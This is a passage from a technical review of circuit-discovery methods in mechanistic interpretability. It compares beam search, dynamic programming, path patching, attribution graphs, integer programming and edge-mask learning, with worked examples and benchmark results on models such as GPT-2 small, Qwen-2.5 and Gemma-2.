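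They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to explain each one as a set of logic gates whose values matched the neurons' activations. This produced 45,543 valid explanations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Even a search that always found the best score would therefore have had to choose among 85 circuits, and the one it chose would still have had, on average, hundreds of valid explanations.

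As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network increased from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

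They also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The full network was too large for them to enumerate its circuits, but its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so if the full network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

The test in these experiments is lenient because a circuit passes if it gives the right answer, even if its output is much less decisive than the model's. Comparing exact outputs would eliminate some of the ties. Preferring smaller circuits would eliminate others, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account of what the network does.

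## Beam search and other searches over whole paths

In a beam search for circuits, each partial solution is usually a path that starts at the logits and has not yet reached the input. Whether keeping several of these paths is worthwhile depends on how a path's effect relates to the scores of its edges.

### How fast the number of paths grows

The earlier count of 23 trillion paths through GPT-2 small included only attention heads. A path can also pass through or skip each MLP, which doubles the options per layer from 13 to 26. That makes $26^{12}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$, paths.

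Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths by 26 but only adds edges between the new components and the old ones. A model twice as deep would have roughly four times as many edges and about $9 \times 10^{33}$ paths. Researchers can score every edge of such a model, but there are too many paths to score them all.

### Working back from the logits

A beam of width $W$ limits the search to a fixed number of paths at a time:

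1. Start with the logits as the only partial path.
2. Extend every partial path back by one edge, in every possible way.
3. Set aside any path that has reached the input embedding. Score the others and keep the best $W$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no partial paths remain, then return the best complete paths.

If $m$ components could come next, each step takes at most $Wm$ evaluations plus a sort. GPT-2 small has 157 candidates (144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding), and its longest paths have 25 edges. A beam of width 10 therefore needs fewer than 40,000 evaluations.

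*Observable Propagation* uses this procedure with path patching as the score. It gives a total running time of $O(nk(pm + m \log m))$ for $n$ steps and a width of $k$, where $p$ is the time needed to patch one path. The method is a beam search whenever $k$ is above 1, although the paper calls it greedy. The "greedy" algorithm in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is also a beam search when $N$ is above 1, because it keeps the best $N$ paths in each round.

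In the earlier four-edge example, growth from the logits took A→L and missed the better path through $B$. A beam with $W = 2$ keeps both A→L, worth 5, and B→L, worth 1. Extending them gives a path through $A$ worth 7 and a path through $B$ worth 10, so the beam finds the best one.

### A path that looks worthless until its last edge

The beam search also fails on a slightly larger network. Suppose two separate columns of components, X and Y, connect the input to the logits. Each column has 12 layers, with one component in the top layer and two in each of the others. Every component feeds all the components in the layer above it in its own column. The edge from the top of column X to the logits scores 1, and the edges from the input into the bottom of column Y score 10. All other edges score 0.

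As the search works back from the logits, every partial path in column X scores 1 and every one in column Y scores 0. The number of partial paths in each column doubles at each layer, reaching 2,048 at the bottom. A beam of width 2 drops column Y at the second layer, and a beam of width 1,000 drops it further down. Column Y's value appears only at the last edge, and only a beam wider than 2,048 still has a path in column Y by then.

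*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure outside circuits, when beam search builds a string of $H$ symbols, as a language model does when it writes text. In the paper's example, a string earns the full reward only if it has a 0 in the first place and throughout the second half, while any string that starts with 1 earns half the reward. The search ranks partial strings by a weighted average of the rewards of their possible completions, which favours strings that start with 1. It loses the best strings unless its width exceeds $2^{H/2-1}$, which is again 2,048 for 24 symbols.

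Rohatgi and colleagues also point out that if each partial solution's score equals the value of its best possible completion, a beam of any width, even 1, finds an optimum, but that score is hard to compute.

### When dynamic programming makes a beam unnecessary

If a path's score is the sum of its edge scores, computing the best completion is easy. Let $D(v)$ be the score of the best path from the input to component $v$, with $D(\text{input}) = 0$. Then

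$$D(v) = \max_{u \to v} \big[ D(u) + s(u \to v) \big].$$

This is dynamic programming. It visits the components in order from the input to the logits and uses each edge once, so the time is linear in the size of the graph. In the four-edge example, $D(A) = 2$ and $D(B) = 9$, so $D(\text{logits}) = \max(2 + 5,\, 9 + 1) = 10$. The two-column network has 90 edges, so this search needs 90 additions to find the path that a beam of width 2,048 misses.

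Beam search does badly there because the beam fills up with near-duplicates. Partial paths that end at the same component have the same possible continuations, so under additive scores only the best of them can be part of the best complete path. The others take up space in the beam unnecessarily. Dynamic programming keeps only the best partial path to each component and safely discards the rest.

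Dynamic programming finds the path with the highest sum of EAP or EAP-IG scores, so a beam search for that path is unnecessary. It also works when a path's score is the product of its edge scores, provided that none are negative, and it can return the best $K$ paths by keeping the best $K$ partial paths at each component. It does not solve the problem of choosing the best set of edges within a budget, because that set may combine several paths that share edges.

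A beam can help when the value of an edge depends on the rest of the path, which happens even in a linear network. Suppose component $C$ outputs the pair (3, 1). Component $D$ adds the first number to the logit, and component $E$ adds the second. Six inputs to $C$ each contribute 0.5 to the first number, and a seventh input, $B$, contributes all of the second.

The best single path is $B \to C \to E$, worth 1. But the route through $D$ looks better from the logits because it carries 3 in total. A search that keeps only the best route from $C$ to the logits chooses $D$ and ends with a path worth 0.5. Greedy search makes the same mistake, while a beam of width 2 keeps both routes and finds the right path. Dynamic programming could avoid the error by tracking both numbers separately, but in GPT-2 small it would have to track the 768 numbers in the residual stream at each position.

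### Completing edges into paths

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution scores with dynamic programming. The method picks the edge outside the circuit with the highest absolute score, finds the highest-scoring complete path that contains it, and adds that path to the circuit. It repeats this $K$ times, which takes $O(K(V + E))$ time for a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges.

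Every edge in the result lies on a complete path, so there is nothing to prune afterwards. In the four-edge example, the method starts from the edge worth 9 and adds the best complete path through it in one step, including the weak edge that blocked greedy growth.

He and colleagues built MINAR for graph neural networks, which process data such as road networks by passing messages between neighbouring points. They trained a small network to compute shortest distances, a task for which earlier theory predicted the smallest possible circuit. MINAR recovered that circuit, which has 10 of the network's 18,240 edges. The circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, and removing the circuit raised the network's error to about 21,871.

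This was an easy test of the search, because training had pushed most weights towards zero. Ranking edges by the size of their weights, without attribution, found the same circuit. In a second network, trained to predict both which points are reachable and how far away they are, MINAR returned 11 of 18,432 edges, which showed that the network derived reachability from its distance estimate rather than computing it separately.

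The main experiments compare ways of scoring edges under one selection rule, so they don't show how much path completion contributes. In a transformer, the rule would also favour long paths, because absolute scores are never negative and a detour through more components can't lower the total unless it skips a high-scoring edge.

### Measuring the effect of a path

Beam search over non-additive effects needs a way to measure one path without disturbing the others. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define this for any set of paths. Their running example is a network with two layers and skip connections:

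$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each copy its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Researchers can feed the clean input to the paths they consider important and the corrupted input to the rest. If the output barely changes, the other paths hardly matter.

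Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(y) = y^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. Corrupting only $x_3$, the path through both layers, gives $1^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$, an effect of 8. Corrupting only $x_2$, which skips $f_0$ but passes through $f_1$, gives 7, an effect of 5. Corrupting both gives 3, an effect of 9, which is less than the 13 obtained by adding the separate effects.

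Whole paths interact just as heads do. Beam search can find the individual paths with the largest effects, but choosing several of them by their separate scores leads to the same errors as choosing heads one at a time.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed explanations by hand, then tested and refined them, rather than searching for paths. One explanation was of induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. An attention head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it copies. In the simple account, an induction head's query and value come directly from the current tokens, and its key comes from a previous token head. The first refinement added paths from the same tokens through the first-layer heads.

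| Input to the induction heads | Explained by the simple account | After the first refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | About 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

On this scale, 100% means the patched model has the same loss as the original on every example, and 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The simple account is the standard textbook explanation, but even the refined version missed about half of what the induction heads do.

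### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, automated the search. IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. To measure a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the logits, the method follows one change from component to component. Let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the components' clean inputs, $x'_a$ the corrupted input to $a$, and $f$ what each component computes. Then

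$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta m_a &= f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \\
\Delta m_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b), \\
\Delta m_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c).
\end{aligned}$$

The method adds the last change, $\Delta m_c$, to the final residual stream and computes the new logits. Every component on the path receives its clean input plus only the change from the component before it, so no other route carries the change. To remove a path instead of corrupting it, the method starts with $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$.

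For the path through both layers of the earlier example, the input changes by −1, so the output of $f_0$ changes by −2. The output of $f_1$ then changes by $(3 - 2)^2 - 3^2 = -8$, the same effect as before. Ordinary edge patching would let the change at $b$ spread to every later component, so the measured effect would include many other paths. IPE reruns only the components on the path. *Observable Propagation* used nearly the same calculation two years earlier.

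The search works back from the logits, like a beam, but with a threshold instead of a fixed width:

1. Take a partial path from the list of unfinished paths, which at first contains only the logits.
2. For each component that could come before it, measure the effect of the extended path.
3. Discard the extension if its effect is below the threshold. Otherwise return it to the list, or save it as complete if it has reached the input.
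4. Stop when the list is empty.

This relies on the assumption that extending a path never raises its effect. If that is true, the search finds every complete path above the threshold, because every partial version of such a path is also above the threshold. Brunello and colleagues base this assumption on the observation that longer paths tend to matter less.

The assumption fails when effects cancel. Suppose $b$ adds two inputs, +5 and −5, and passes the total to the logits. Its output is 0, so removing it changes nothing, and the search discards it. But the two complete paths through $b$ have effects of +5 and −5. Like the paths in column Y, they seem to have no effect until their last edge is included.

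Searching forward from the input would let the method reuse changes it had already calculated. But measuring an unfinished forward path exactly requires a full run of the model, because the change could still reach the logits by many routes. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating these effects with gradients, but this worked poorly in the early layers, where a wrong choice does the most damage.

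### What IPE found

On IOI, with a threshold of $10^{-4}$, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes but only 47.6% of the edges in the manual circuit, not counting the negative name movers. These figures don't measure how much the search included from outside the manual circuit. Combining the circuits from path removal and path corruption recovered all the nodes.

The MIB benchmark evaluates rankings of edges. To enter it, Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of all the paths that contain it. The table compares the two versions of IPE with other methods.

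| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| IPE, paths removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, paths corrupted | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

In GPT-2 small, switching from removal to corruption tripled CPR, although the search procedure was the same. The benchmark itself patches with corrupted activations, so scores based on corruption predict its results better. The two versions also used different measures. The removal version used the percentage change in the correct word's logit, while the corrupted version used

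$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is the original answer, $t'$ is the answer to the corrupted prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are probabilities before and after patching. If the original answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the other rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the score is $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$.

Exact edge patching, which doesn't consider whole paths, did slightly better than IPE on GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the benchmark only accepts edge scores, and converting paths to edge scores loses any information about which edges belong together.

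On Qwen-2.5, IPE's CPR of 0.35 was barely above random, and on a multiple-choice task it reached only 0.45. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges, since the model has many more layers and therefore far more paths. The search would find more edges with a lower threshold, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. It also keeps reaching the same strong edges through different paths, so much of the extra computation adds nothing new to the ranking.

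### Beam against greedy search

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of greedy and beam search on the same circuit task with the same scores. The closest evidence is an appendix in which Brunello and colleagues mention two alternatives to their threshold. One extends the best partial path first until it has found $N$ complete paths, and the other is a beam search that keeps the top $K$ paths at each depth. The three methods seemed to perform similarly in limited tests, but the researchers give no figures and none of the methods is a greedy search, so it remains unclear how much a wider beam helps.

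Researchers still use simpler searches. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) traces attention between token positions back from the output. It blocks one connection in more and more layers, and keeps the connection once accuracy drops by more than 2 percentage points. Each position it keeps becomes a new target. The paper describes the result as a sufficient circuit, not necessarily the smallest or the only one.

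Another way to reduce computation is to prune the graph before searching for paths. Work on path-level "skill" circuits cuts the graph to a small faithful subgraph, then tests which remaining paths recur across examples of one skill. *APP* (2025) similarly uses task-specific pruning to speed up path patching. But if pruning removes an important edge, the search can't find any path through it.

### Summing over all paths

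Adding up all the paths through a linear graph is easy, even when finding the best one is hard. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this in *Circuit Tracing* to avoid searching. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed and replace its MLPs with a transcoder, a trained substitute that writes their output as a sum of a few active features. For one prompt, each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms for what the transcoder misses. This network of contributions is called an attribution graph.

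Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$, using absolute values so that the shares add up to 1. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ contains the sums over all two-edge paths, $A^3$ over all three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is therefore

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

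where $I$ is the identity matrix. One matrix inverse covers every path, however many there are.

In the four-edge example, shares rank the path through $A$ first, whereas additive scores rank the path through $B$ first. Component $A$ supplies 5/6 of the input to the logits and $B$ supplies 1/6. Each gets all of its own input from the network's input, so the paths have strengths of 5/6 and 1/6. The edge into $B$ has a high score of 9, but it has little effect on the logits because $B$ passes on so little. Even a perfect search would therefore return a different path under each scoring rule.

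Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the logits and keep those that account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They say the cut-offs are arbitrary and were chosen to keep the graphs readable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also prunes its feature circuits by total influence.

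Taking absolute values keeps a feature from being dropped when its helpful and harmful routes cancel, but it also hides whether the feature's overall influence helps or hurts. Absolute values also can't recover a feature whose inputs cancel so completely that it never becomes active, because that feature has no node in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions. Influence predicted this change better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logits. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. These tests remove one feature at a time, so they don't show how well influence predicts the effect of removing many features together.

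An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moves between positions, but not why the model attends to those positions. This is a larger limitation for a task like IOI, because the graph would leave out much of the role of the S-inhibition heads.

Building the full graph takes a backward pass for each active feature, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts. For those prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a greedy search. They start from the logits, trace the inputs of the $k$ most influential nodes found so far, recalculate the influence of every node, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. Unlike a beam search, this search never discards a node permanently, so it can return to one that looked unimportant if its estimated influence rises.

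## Exact selection by integer programming

For any fixed set of scores, integer linear programming finds the exact best set of edges within a budget, which searching for single paths does not do. It can also test for search error if we replace only the greedy search, keep the same scores, and check whether the circuits improve. Nikankin and colleagues ran this test in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*.

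### When sorting is already optimal

If every set of $k$ edges can form a circuit, taking the $k$ highest-scoring edges maximises the total score. Any other set of $k$ edges lacks at least one of these and includes an edge from outside the top $k$, and replacing that edge with the missing one never lowers the total.

The swap can fail when the edges have to connect. In the earlier four-edge example, the edge worth 9 is useless without the weak edge that connects it to the logits.

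Greedy growth from the logits is often optimal too. Suppose each of the top $n$ edges by score has a route to the logits through other top-$n$ edges. Until the search has added them all, at least one of those remaining leads into the current circuit, and the search adds it before any lower-scoring edge, so it ends with exactly the top $n$. An exact method can reach a higher total only if a high-scoring edge reaches the logits only through a low-scoring one, or if pruning later removes edges whose source has no input.

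### The program

The program has a variable $x_e$ for each edge, equal to 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 otherwise, and a variable $y_v$ for each node. With $a(e)$ for the score of edge $e$, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max \quad & \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_e x_e \le k, \qquad y_{\text{input}} = y_{\text{logits}} = 1, \\
& x_e \le y_u \ \text{ and } \ x_e \le y_v && \text{for each edge } e \text{ from } u \text{ to } v, \\
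& \sum_{e \text{ out of } v} x_e \ge y_v && \text{for each node } v \text{ except the logits}, \\
& \sum_{e \text{ into } v} x_e \ge y_v && \text{for each node } v \text{ except the input}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line sets the budget and puts both ends of the network in the circuit. The third allows an edge in the circuit only if the nodes at both its ends are also in it. The last two lines give every node in the circuit at least one outgoing and one incoming edge.

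These local conditions ensure that every chosen edge lies on a path from the input to the logits. Starting from any chosen edge, one can keep following chosen edges backwards, and because the computation graph has no cycles, this walk must end at the input. Following chosen edges forwards must likewise end at the logits.

In the four-edge example, component $A$ has one possible input edge and one possible output edge. The constraints force the circuit to include both or neither, so $x_{IA} = x_{AL} = y_A$, and the same holds for $B$. The program shrinks to

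$$\max \; 7y_A + 10y_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2y_A + 2y_B \le k.$$

With $k = 2$ there is room for one component, and the answer is $B$, for a total of 10. Greedy growth scored 7.

Solvers avoid trying every subset by first allowing the variables to take fractional values. With $k = 3$, the best fractional solution is $y_B = 1$ and $y_A = 0.5$, which scores 13.5, so no real circuit can score higher. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. With $y_A = 0$, the best score is 10. With $y_A = 1$, the fractional bound is 12, so this branch could still contain a better circuit, but its only whole-number solution scores 7. The best score is again 10. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

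The budget is an upper limit, so if scores keep their signs, the best solution can leave part of it unused rather than add harmful edges. Greedy growth keeps adding edges until it has $n$.

### Unstable signs and a share for positive edges

Nikankin and colleagues combined the program with two other changes, which act on the scores and on the mix of edges.

One is a filter for edges whose scores are unreliable. Across ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. The filter uses bootstrapping: it draws $\tau$ new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, scores every edge on each, and computes

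$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores and $z = 1.96$. An edge survives if this whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or the negative side.

The filter is more lenient than the 95% confidence level suggests. The standard deviation of the bootstrapped scores already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. For an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.032, which excludes zero, but the usual bootstrap interval would run from −0.019 to 0.059.

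The other change sets a minimum share of positive edges, the positive-negative ratio. Ranking by magnitude, which suits CMD, can fill a circuit with harmful edges. With a budget of ten edges and a ratio of 0.6, the greedy version takes the six highest positive edges, then the four remaining edges with the largest magnitude. In the integer program, the ratio becomes one more constraint:

$$\sum_{e:\,a(e) > 0} x_e \ge \text{PNR} \cdot k.$$

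### What exact selection changed

The experiment used EAP-IG scores for GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. This table shows CMD (lower is better) on the validation data. The last two columns show results for greedy selection with the filter or the ratio.

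| Model and task | Greedy | Integer program | Greedy + filter | Greedy + ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 0.0965 | 0.0221 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 0.2849 | 0.0217 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 0.0350 | 0.0606 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 0.3260 | 0.1484 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 0.0906 | 0.1058 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 0.0489 | 0.0548 |

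The next table gives CPR, where higher is better.

| Model and task | Greedy | Integer program | Greedy + filter | Program + filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 2.92 | 3.19 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.35 | 5.61 | 5.44 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.242 | 1.384 | 1.255 | 1.351 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.822 | 1.824 | 1.914 | 1.926 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.922 | 1.920 | 1.985 | 2.010 |

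By itself, the integer program beat greedy search on CMD in three of six cases and on CPR in two of six. The full results also include combinations of the filter and the ratio. Across all pairs of settings that differ only in the search, the integer program did better in 14 of 24 on CMD and 5 of 12 on CPR, or about half overall.

The filter had a much clearer effect, raising CPR in all six cases and accounting for most of the combined method's gains on IOI. But it made CMD more than ten times worse for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, probably because circuits without the filtered edges stay far from the full model even at large sizes. The filter is also sensitive to the number of resamples. For Qwen-2.5 on MCQA, CPR fell from 1.39 with five to 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen.

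The ratio nearly halved CMD for GPT-2 small under greedy selection. With the integer program, ratios from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no ratio, while lower ratios often changed it. A minimum share of positive edges can't have this effect, because a circuit with at least 90% positive edges also meets a minimum of 30%. Either the code differs from the printed constraint or the solver did not always return the best solution.

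On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues compared greedy search with the program plus the ratio on CMD, and with the program plus the filter on CPR. Each combination beat greedy search in four of six comparisons. The four CMD wins were the cases where adding the ratio to the program had made no difference in validation, so they measure the effect of exact selection almost directly. The improvements were between 1% and 5%. One of these improvements was for Gemma-2 on ARC, where the program had been 14% worse than greedy search in validation, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

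### Higher totals, similar faithfulness

In early experiments, the program reached much higher totals than greedy search, but faithfulness hardly rose. Nikankin and colleagues, who give no figures for the totals, blame the attribution scores and suggest that exact selection could achieve its full benefit with better ones.

The unstable signs support this explanation, but better scores for single edges might not be enough. A linear objective gives each edge a fixed value whatever else the circuit includes, so with exact noising scores even an exact solver can leave out both edges of an OR gate without worsening the objective. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the same point algebraically by noting that no rescaling of an additive map can represent a response that contains a product such as $a_i a_j$. In the earlier benchmark table, exact single-edge patching also had a far worse CMD than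 EAP-IG for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, though Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow.

The two searches may also have chosen nearly the same edges at most circuit sizes. At 20% of the edges, a GPT-2 small circuit has about 6,500 edges connecting only 158 nodes. Greedy growth has probably reached every important component by then, which leaves few strong edges that it cannot add. Mueller and colleagues used plain top-$n$ selection for most of their benchmark, and found greedy growth necessary only for a method that scores edges by the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input. The connection requirement can matter more in other settings. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), replacing top-$k$ selection with a greedy rule that keeps circuits connected raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness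 curve on IOI by 0.81.

CPR and CMD would barely change if exact selection improved only small circuits. Both metrics measure areas, and the four smallest circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 1% of the edges, account for only about 1.4% of the weight, while the 20% and 50% circuits account for 60%. If exact selection raised faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 at all four small sizes, CPR would rise by less than 0.01. Comparing faithfulness and edge overlap at each size would be a better test, because a greedy search is most likely to miss a strong edge in small circuits.

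The largest model in the experiment had about 2 billion parameters. Deeper models have longer chains of edges, which could give greedy search more chances to fail but could also make additive scores less accurate. The results therefore suggest that search error was small for these scores and metrics, but they do not show that it is small in general.

### Adding pairs to the objective

The natural way to include interactions is to give pairs of edges their own scores:

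$$\max \; \sum_e a(e)\,x_e + \sum_{e < f} b(e,f)\,x_e x_f.$$

An OR gate with an output of 1 then has $a = 1$ for each edge and $b = -1$ for the pair, so the second edge adds nothing. An AND gate has $a = 0$ for each edge and $b = 1$. The program is now quadratic because it multiplies variables.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive the leading pair term for two edges that enter the same component at the same token position. If patching changes what the edges carry by $\Delta m_e$ and $\Delta m_f$, the interaction is approximately

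$$\Delta m_e^\top \, Q \, \Delta m_f,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric with respect to the component's input, taken on the clean prompt. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes, so the formula may be poor for full patches, which can be large.

A linear solver can still handle the products. Each $x_e x_f$ becomes a new variable $z_{ef}$ with the constraints

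$$z_{ef} \le x_e, \qquad z_{ef} \le x_f, \qquad z_{ef} \ge x_e + x_f - 1.$$

The difficulty is the number of pairs, which exceeds 500 million in GPT-2 small. Only about 1.6 million pairs enter the same input of the same component. But restricting the program to those would leave out interactions between components in different layers, such as S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them.

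There appears to be no published circuit search that solves such a program over edges. The closest attempt is by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, who applied a similar program to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Choose three layers, which contain 96 heads.
2. Switch off 5,000 random subsets of these heads and measure accuracy on 120 history questions each time.
3. Fit boosted decision trees that predict accuracy from the set of remaining heads.
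4. Convert the trees into a sum of scores for single heads and for groups of heads.
5. Use integer programming to find the subset of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy.

They compared this with a linear model fitted to the same measurements, for which sorting the heads is optimal. Including interactions gave higher accuracy on new questions at every size tested, in early, middle and late layers. Both methods optimised their predictions exactly, so the difference came from the predictions rather than the search. The test left the rest of the network intact and did not require the heads to connect to one another.

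Interactions may matter less when the aim is to find a few strong heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method with 300 measurements over all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 measurements over 96 heads. For this comparison, the paper switched off only the top five heads for mathematics and gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget.

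Solving exactly for the best pairwise score can also give very poor solutions. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured every way of removing a few groups of layers from several language models, so they knew the true optimum. The best solution under a pairwise model was 189 to 226,000 times worse than that optimum. A greedy search that measured each pruned model directly found the true optimum for 13 of 20 budgets.

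The pairwise model failed because damage levels off once a model has stopped working. Suppose that removing any one of four critical layers raises the loss by 5, and removing any two raises it by 6. Each of the six pairs then gets an interaction of −4. For removing all four layers, the pairwise model predicts a change in loss of $4 \times 5 - 6 \times 4 = -4$, which is an improvement. An exact solver will therefore choose to remove all four, even though they are critical.

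### Solving time

Nikankin and colleagues used Cbc, an open-source solver, and limited their study to three models because of the computation required. They report that solving scales poorly with the number of edges, but give no running times. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times across the shared-task entries.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so the linear program has about 32,600 variables and 65,000 constraints. The same count gives about 74,000 edges for Gemma-2 2B, 180,000 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 1.6 million for Llama-3.1 8B. Qwen-2.5 has more edges than Gemma-2 despite having fewer parameters, because it has more heads. The benchmark also requires circuits of nine sizes, each solved separately, and testing nine positive-edge ratios at each size brings the total to 81 programs for each model and task.

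Quadratic programs are practical when there are few components. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (Jansen, Rausch and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose which transformer blocks to delete. Checking all 5.59 billion ways to remove 12 of 40 blocks took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU, and checking the 29 billion ways to remove 8 of 80 took about two days. Tabu search, a heuristic that avoids returning to recent solutions, reliably found the same optima within seconds. But when the team removed half the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained it, the program's 18th-best solution did better on several benchmarks than its best one. In the ProxySPEX experiment on heads, solving the program took negligible time compared with the 5,000 measurements, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

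When a linear program is too large to finish, the solver can still return the best circuit it has found and an upper bound on the total score, such as the 13.5 in the four-edge example. If the bound for a larger model were close to the greedy total, exact search could improve only slightly on the greedy circuit under those scores.

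## Learning or sampling whole sets of components

Integer programming finds the best set of edges under fixed scores, but those scores come from measuring edges one at a time. Other methods change many components together, measure the effect on the model's output, and use that measurement instead of fixed scores to improve the whole set.

### A mask over every edge

Edge Pruning, the 2024 method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called its mask. A mask of 1 lets through the clean activation, a mask of 0 lets through the corrupted one, and a mask of 0.3 lets through a blend of 30% clean and 70% corrupted. The output of component $i$ becomes

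$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\Big),$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$, $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the corrupted prompt, and the sum includes the embedded input. With every mask at 1, this is the full model. The output changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can train them while the model's own weights stay fixed.

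If $L$ is the loss, the gradient for one mask is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ji}} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^\top\,\nabla_i L,$$

where $\nabla_i L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $i$. This is the EAP score with its sign reversed. EAP computes it once, with every edge intact, while Edge Pruning recomputes it at every step with all the other masks at their current values. The estimate for an edge therefore depends on what else remains in the circuit.

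The OR gate shows why this helps. With masks $z_1$ and $z_2$ on its two inputs, its output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_1 - z_2)$. At first both masks are 1 and the output has zero gradient with respect to each, so a penalty on circuit size lowers both. Once their sum falls below 1, lowering either one further reduces the output, and the gradient of the loss opposes the penalty. One-shot scoring lacks this correction and drops both edges.

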